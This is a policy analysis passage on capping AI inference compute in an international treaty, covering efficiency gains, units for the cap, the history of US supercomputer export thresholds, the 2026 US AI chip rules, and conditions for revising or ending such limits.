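Estimates of progress differ partly because they measure different things. The 74% gain between the two Nvidia chip generations comes from test results for one model, while Nvidia claims a gain of 2.5 to 3.7 times. The tested gain per watt was only about 6%.

MIRI assumes, based on Ho and colleagues (2024), that better algorithms reduce the computation needed threefold each year, and adds that the trend in more recent data appears much faster. Both rates are for training. Inference may gain less, because developers usually split a reduction in training computation between a smaller model and less training data. If they split it evenly, a threefold reduction shrinks the model, and the computation per token, by a factor of only 1.7 (the square root of three). Distillation, speculative decoding and better scheduling bring further gains in inference.

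AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Some of this growth comes from larger training runs, so it doesn't measure efficiency gains alone.

Price per token is the least useful of these measures for a verifier. It depends on chips and software, but also on competition, profit margins and whether a company sells at a loss to win customers. Price trends also differ depending on whether they track the same model or the same quality of answer. If an hour on either generation of Nvidia chip cost the same, a token from an unchanged model would become 1.74 times cheaper with the new chip. If software also improved threefold in that time, an answer of unchanged quality would become 5.2 times cheaper. A sudden fall in price may be a reason to question an operator, but it is weak evidence of a breach.

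### What a fixed cap allows after three years

Suppose efficiency at inference does improve threefold a year. Under a fixed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the permitted output after three years is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times what it was at the start. To hold output constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to 10^20 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. For a yearly gain g and t years:

permitted output = starting output × g^t

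cap that holds output constant = starting cap ÷ g^t

| Yearly efficiency gain | Output after three years under a fixed cap | Cap that holds output constant | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.9 times | 2.0 × 10^19 | 20,600 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^18 | 3,700 |
| 5 times | 125 times | 8.0 × 10^17 | 800 |

Aguirre's cap would initially allow 710,000 copies of a 100-billion-parameter model to run at 100 times human speed. If efficiency tripled every year, the same cap would allow about 19 million copies of equal ability after three years.

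Lowering the cap to offset efficiency gains can make breaches harder to find. Satellites can find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not much below that. If efficiency triples each year, a cap that keeps output constant drops below this size after about two years and one month. After that, a site could exceed the cap and still be too small for satellites to find. At this rate of growth, the parties can't keep the limit tight and breaches easy to find for long.

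### Which units hold up best

The choice of unit determines how often the parties have to revise the limit. The next table combines a move of one chip generation, from GB300 to Vera Rubin, with a threefold gain from software. It assumes that rated FLOP/s rises in line with the test results.

| Unit of the cap | Permitted output after both changes |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.2 times |
| Electricity | 3.2 times |
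| FLOP/s | 3 times |
| Tokens per second | the same number of tokens |

A cap on the number of chips allows more computing with every new generation. The amount allowed by a cap on electricity rises much less in this comparison, but only because the newer chip uses so much more electricity. If Nvidia's highest claim of 3.7 times is right, a cap on electricity would allow 6.8 times the output.

Tokens per second seems the most stable unit for a cap, because the cap holds total output steady even if progress makes models smaller. But if progress makes each token more useful, the same cap permits more work, and no meter would detect the increase.

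Tokens are still the better unit for a limit on speed per stream. A stream capped at 100 tokens per second can't exceed that speed on any chip, so the limit loosens only if each token becomes more valuable. A limit on total throughput in FLOP/s needs regular revision.

### What happened to limits on fast computers

The United States has decades of experience with computing-speed thresholds from controlling exports of fast computers. From 1991 it rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In February 1994 a Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS. In August 2000 the threshold for requiring a licence to export to countries such as Russia and China became 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. In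 January 2002 the president raised it from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the export control threshold for computers had been revised seven times since 1993 and had risen nearly a thousandfold over eight years, with most of the increase in the last two. On average, the threshold more than doubled every year. The usual justification for raising it was that foreign buyers could soon get the newly permitted computers anyway.

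GAO found the evidence for the 2002 increase weak. The process began with a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report predicted that by early 2002 ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which would perform close to the new limit. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making them. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not done a formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. An AI treaty could face the same problem, since the companies under the limit know the most about how fast the technology is advancing and have a stake in how that pace is judged.

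The United States also acted without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates such controls. State Department officials warned that this could make later agreements harder, but the other members eventually followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) shows that revisions agreed in December 2002 raised the group's level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

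By then officials and companies already considered MTOPS outdated, but its replacement took until April 2006. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the old formula put cheap standard machines on a level with specialised supercomputers. It counted operations on short numbers, which overstated some machines' scientific performance by as much as a factor of two. The new measure, "adjusted peak performance", counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits:

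adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit FLOP/s)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised type, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The first supercomputer threshold, in 2006, was 0.75 WT. A single H100, which does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, would rate about 10 WT, more than 13 times that threshold. A chip built only for the short numbers common in AI would rate zero. The change fixed the measure for the scientific computers of the time but made it useless for limiting AI.

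The rules for adding up processors show how a narrow definition of "one system" can miss a large cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives ratings for two machines built from processors of the same speed. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors on its own special network rates 6.4 WT. A cluster of ordinary four-processor servers linked by Ethernet rates 0.006 WT however many servers it has, because the formula counts only the fastest server. With 1,024 servers, the cluster would have as many processors as the Cray but about a thousandth of the rating. Agents that cooperate by exchanging text would still work well over such a network.

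Under the new measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the threshold after the Wassenaar meeting of December 2009, again in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, and again after the meetings of 2013 and 2015.

Some controls continued after the sale. Under the 2006 rule, a company that needed a licence to send a high-performance computer to China, Russia or certain other countries had to submit a safeguard plan signed by the user. Exporters also had to file reports so that officials could check on computers after delivery, which is called post-shipment verification. A right to check did not guarantee that officials knew how the computers were used. GAO wrote in 2002 that the United States had been unable to monitor the use of many of the computers it exported to places such as China.

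This history suggests that a computing threshold will not last, but it is only a partial guide to a rate cap. Export thresholds went up because they were meant to control the most powerful machines, and ordinary ones kept catching up. A cap meant to hold AI output constant would have to go down, so governments would have to tell companies every year to use less of the equipment they already owned, which no government in this history had to do.

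### The American limits on AI chips in 2026

The current American rules for AI chips come closer to a speed limit than the old ones did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It lets officials consider exports to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if a chip stays below two limits:

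- total processing performance below 21,000
- total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Total processing performance, which MIRI's companion treaty also uses, is speed multiplied by bits, counted here in trillions. The H200 scores 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832, and AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, 1% under the limit. The rule names both chips as examples. JD Supra reports that it implemented a decision President Trump had announced in December 2025 to allow their sale in return for a 25% fee. The limits therefore seem to have been set to fit products the government had already decided to allow. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% import tariff that uses the same two measures.

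Together the limits restrict both a chip's speed on a single stream and its total throughput. With the 70-billion-weight model, a chip just below the limits could run one stream at about 93 tokens per second and, at 16 bits, produce about 9,400 tokens per second in total.

The limits apply to each chip, so a buyer can exceed 93 tokens per second by linking permitted chips. Exporters have to state how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, but this rule doesn't limit that speed. A processor that keeps a model's weights in memory on the processor itself, as Cerebras' does, could be extremely fast and still have low bandwidth to DRAM, the usual type of separate memory chip, so only the performance score would restrict it.

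Some of the rule's procedures would suit a treaty. The exporter has to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch or last shipment. An independent laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, but the laboratory must be American, which China would be unlikely to accept in a treaty.

The rule also limits quantity. For any given product, China may receive at most half the total processing performance that American customers have received. The permitted amount grows with American sales, so the rule doesn't hold either country to a fixed amount of computing.

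When the rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Ten months later the Commerce Department tightened China's access again.

### Keeping a limit up to date

Pistillo and colleagues want any compute threshold to come with a mechanism for updating it. One part could be a declared baseline for each approved model on each type of chip. The operator would state the combination's electricity use and its tokens per second at several batch sizes. For ten models, five chips and four batch sizes, inspectors would have 200 throughput figures to check, which is manageable. The 2006 Commerce guide has a sensible rule that machines with several modes be rated in their fastest one.

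Baselines go out of date when software changes. According to the same guide, software tuning can double a program's performance, but the rating leaves software out to keep the calculation simple. That made sense for a machine that crossed a border once, but a treaty that applies continuously needs to account for software because a doubling in performance is too large to ignore.

Operators could also give notice of upgrades. To protect trade secrets, they might report the size of a gain but not how they achieved it. The reporting requirement would have to apply to the total gain since the last declared baseline. If it applied only when a single upgrade raised output by more than 10%, ten successive upgrades of 9% each would more than double output without a report.

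With a timetable for lowering the cap, the parties would not have to renegotiate it each year. If they expected efficiency to triple every year, they would cut the cap by 24% every quarter. But if efficiency grew fivefold a year, the permitted output after three years would be 4.6 times what they intended. If it grew only 1.7-fold, the permitted output would be less than a fifth of what they intended. The parties could correct for this by running an agreed set of tasks on a reference chip every few months and adjusting the next cut.

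Operators would object to such cuts. An operator that started with 101,000 H100s, exactly at Aguirre's cap, could use only 3,700 of them after three years. Its customers would get as much as before, but chips that cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices would stand idle. Keep the Future Human would have an international agency decide on such cuts, and that agency would probably face the same kind of pressure from industry as the Commerce Department did, with much more at stake.

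Compliance is easier to measure when limits are set in physical units, such as watts or bytes of memory traffic per second. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits this way, on the displacement of warships and the diameter of their guns. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that alternatives to MTOPS, including counting processors or adding memory bandwidth to the formula, raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to reveal more of their secrets. Twenty years later it used memory bandwidth, so those problems must have been solvable. Limits in physical units still don't prevent gains from software.

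Money is a poor unit for a limit on computing because a fixed sum buys more as computing gets cheaper, so the limit loosens without any change to its text. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a limit of this kind, combining a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million.

Freezing the software is the most direct way to keep software improvements from eroding a cap. MIRI expects inspectors to keep a "whitelist" that restricts monitored training to algorithms that existed before the agreement. If a treaty also restricted inference to approved models and serving software, a cap in FLOP/s would hold output roughly constant without annual cuts. The freeze would have major drawbacks, because companies couldn't use improvements that save electricity and inspectors would have to approve urgent security fixes quickly.

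### Starting with a low limit

MIRI proposes setting thresholds low from the start because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws, which relate computation to how well a model predicts text, assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are currently changing. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

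MIRI describes its thresholds as two gambles. The first is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. The second is that illegal research after that date won't make it possible to train one with 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which runs need no approval. MIRI would rather keep the limits low than raise them to make monitoring easier, but it sets the lower threshold high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

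Efficiency gains before the agreement takes effect could also weaken its thresholds. MIRI envisions the agreement taking effect one to two years after its proposal. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve as much as a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the old efficiency. That range includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. A threshold set below the compute used for those models might therefore allow equally capable new ones as soon as it takes effect. Scher and colleagues make the thresholds adjustable for such reasons, and rely on research restrictions to slow the efficiency gains.

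The argument from uncertainty is weaker for a rate cap, because governments can test a model before they decide how fast it may run. But a low starting cap still gains time:

years until the margin is gone = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly gain)

If the parties set the cap at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous, a threefold yearly gain uses up the margin in 2.1 years, and a fivefold gain in 1.4. Setting the cap at a hundredth of that level only doubles these times. A low initial cap is useful, but it can't replace later revisions.

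### Loosening or ending the limit

A treaty also needs rules for what happens if the danger recedes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most deal with a state that wants to leave early. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. He grades the options by how well they track the real risk, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have good precedent.

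| Condition | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the limit stays | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
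| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's judgements. Progress in preparedness is the condition that tracks the risk best, but it is hard to define because experts don't agree on what would make advanced AI safe. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last years before it getting ready. Judging by incidents would give anyone who wants to keep the limit a reason to cause an incident.

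Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Of 86 international agreements in a study he cites, about 28% have notice periods of four months or less.

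Finke's timings are meant for a limit on training computation and would have to change for a rate cap. With a threefold gain each year, the output allowed by a fixed cap would grow 243-fold in five years, and almost 2,200-fold by the end of a two-year extension. The parties would have to revise the cap several times before they first met to discuss relaxing it.

Finke chose a four-month notice period so that members could respond if an outsider started building a large data centre. But a state that leaves a rate cap may already own all the chips it needs, and could run them at full speed within hours of unsealing them. Notice would protect the other parties only if the seals and meters had to stay in place until the notice period ended.

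A state could use fast progress in computing as an excuse to leave the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can cite a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, it affects an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms their obligations. If the treaty stated the rate of efficiency gain its drafters expected, a party could hardly claim that ordinary progress was unforeseen. A sudden jump far above that rate would be harder to rule out as a reason for leaving, so the parties would do better to agree in advance to hold an emergency meeting if one occurs than to argue about it afterwards.
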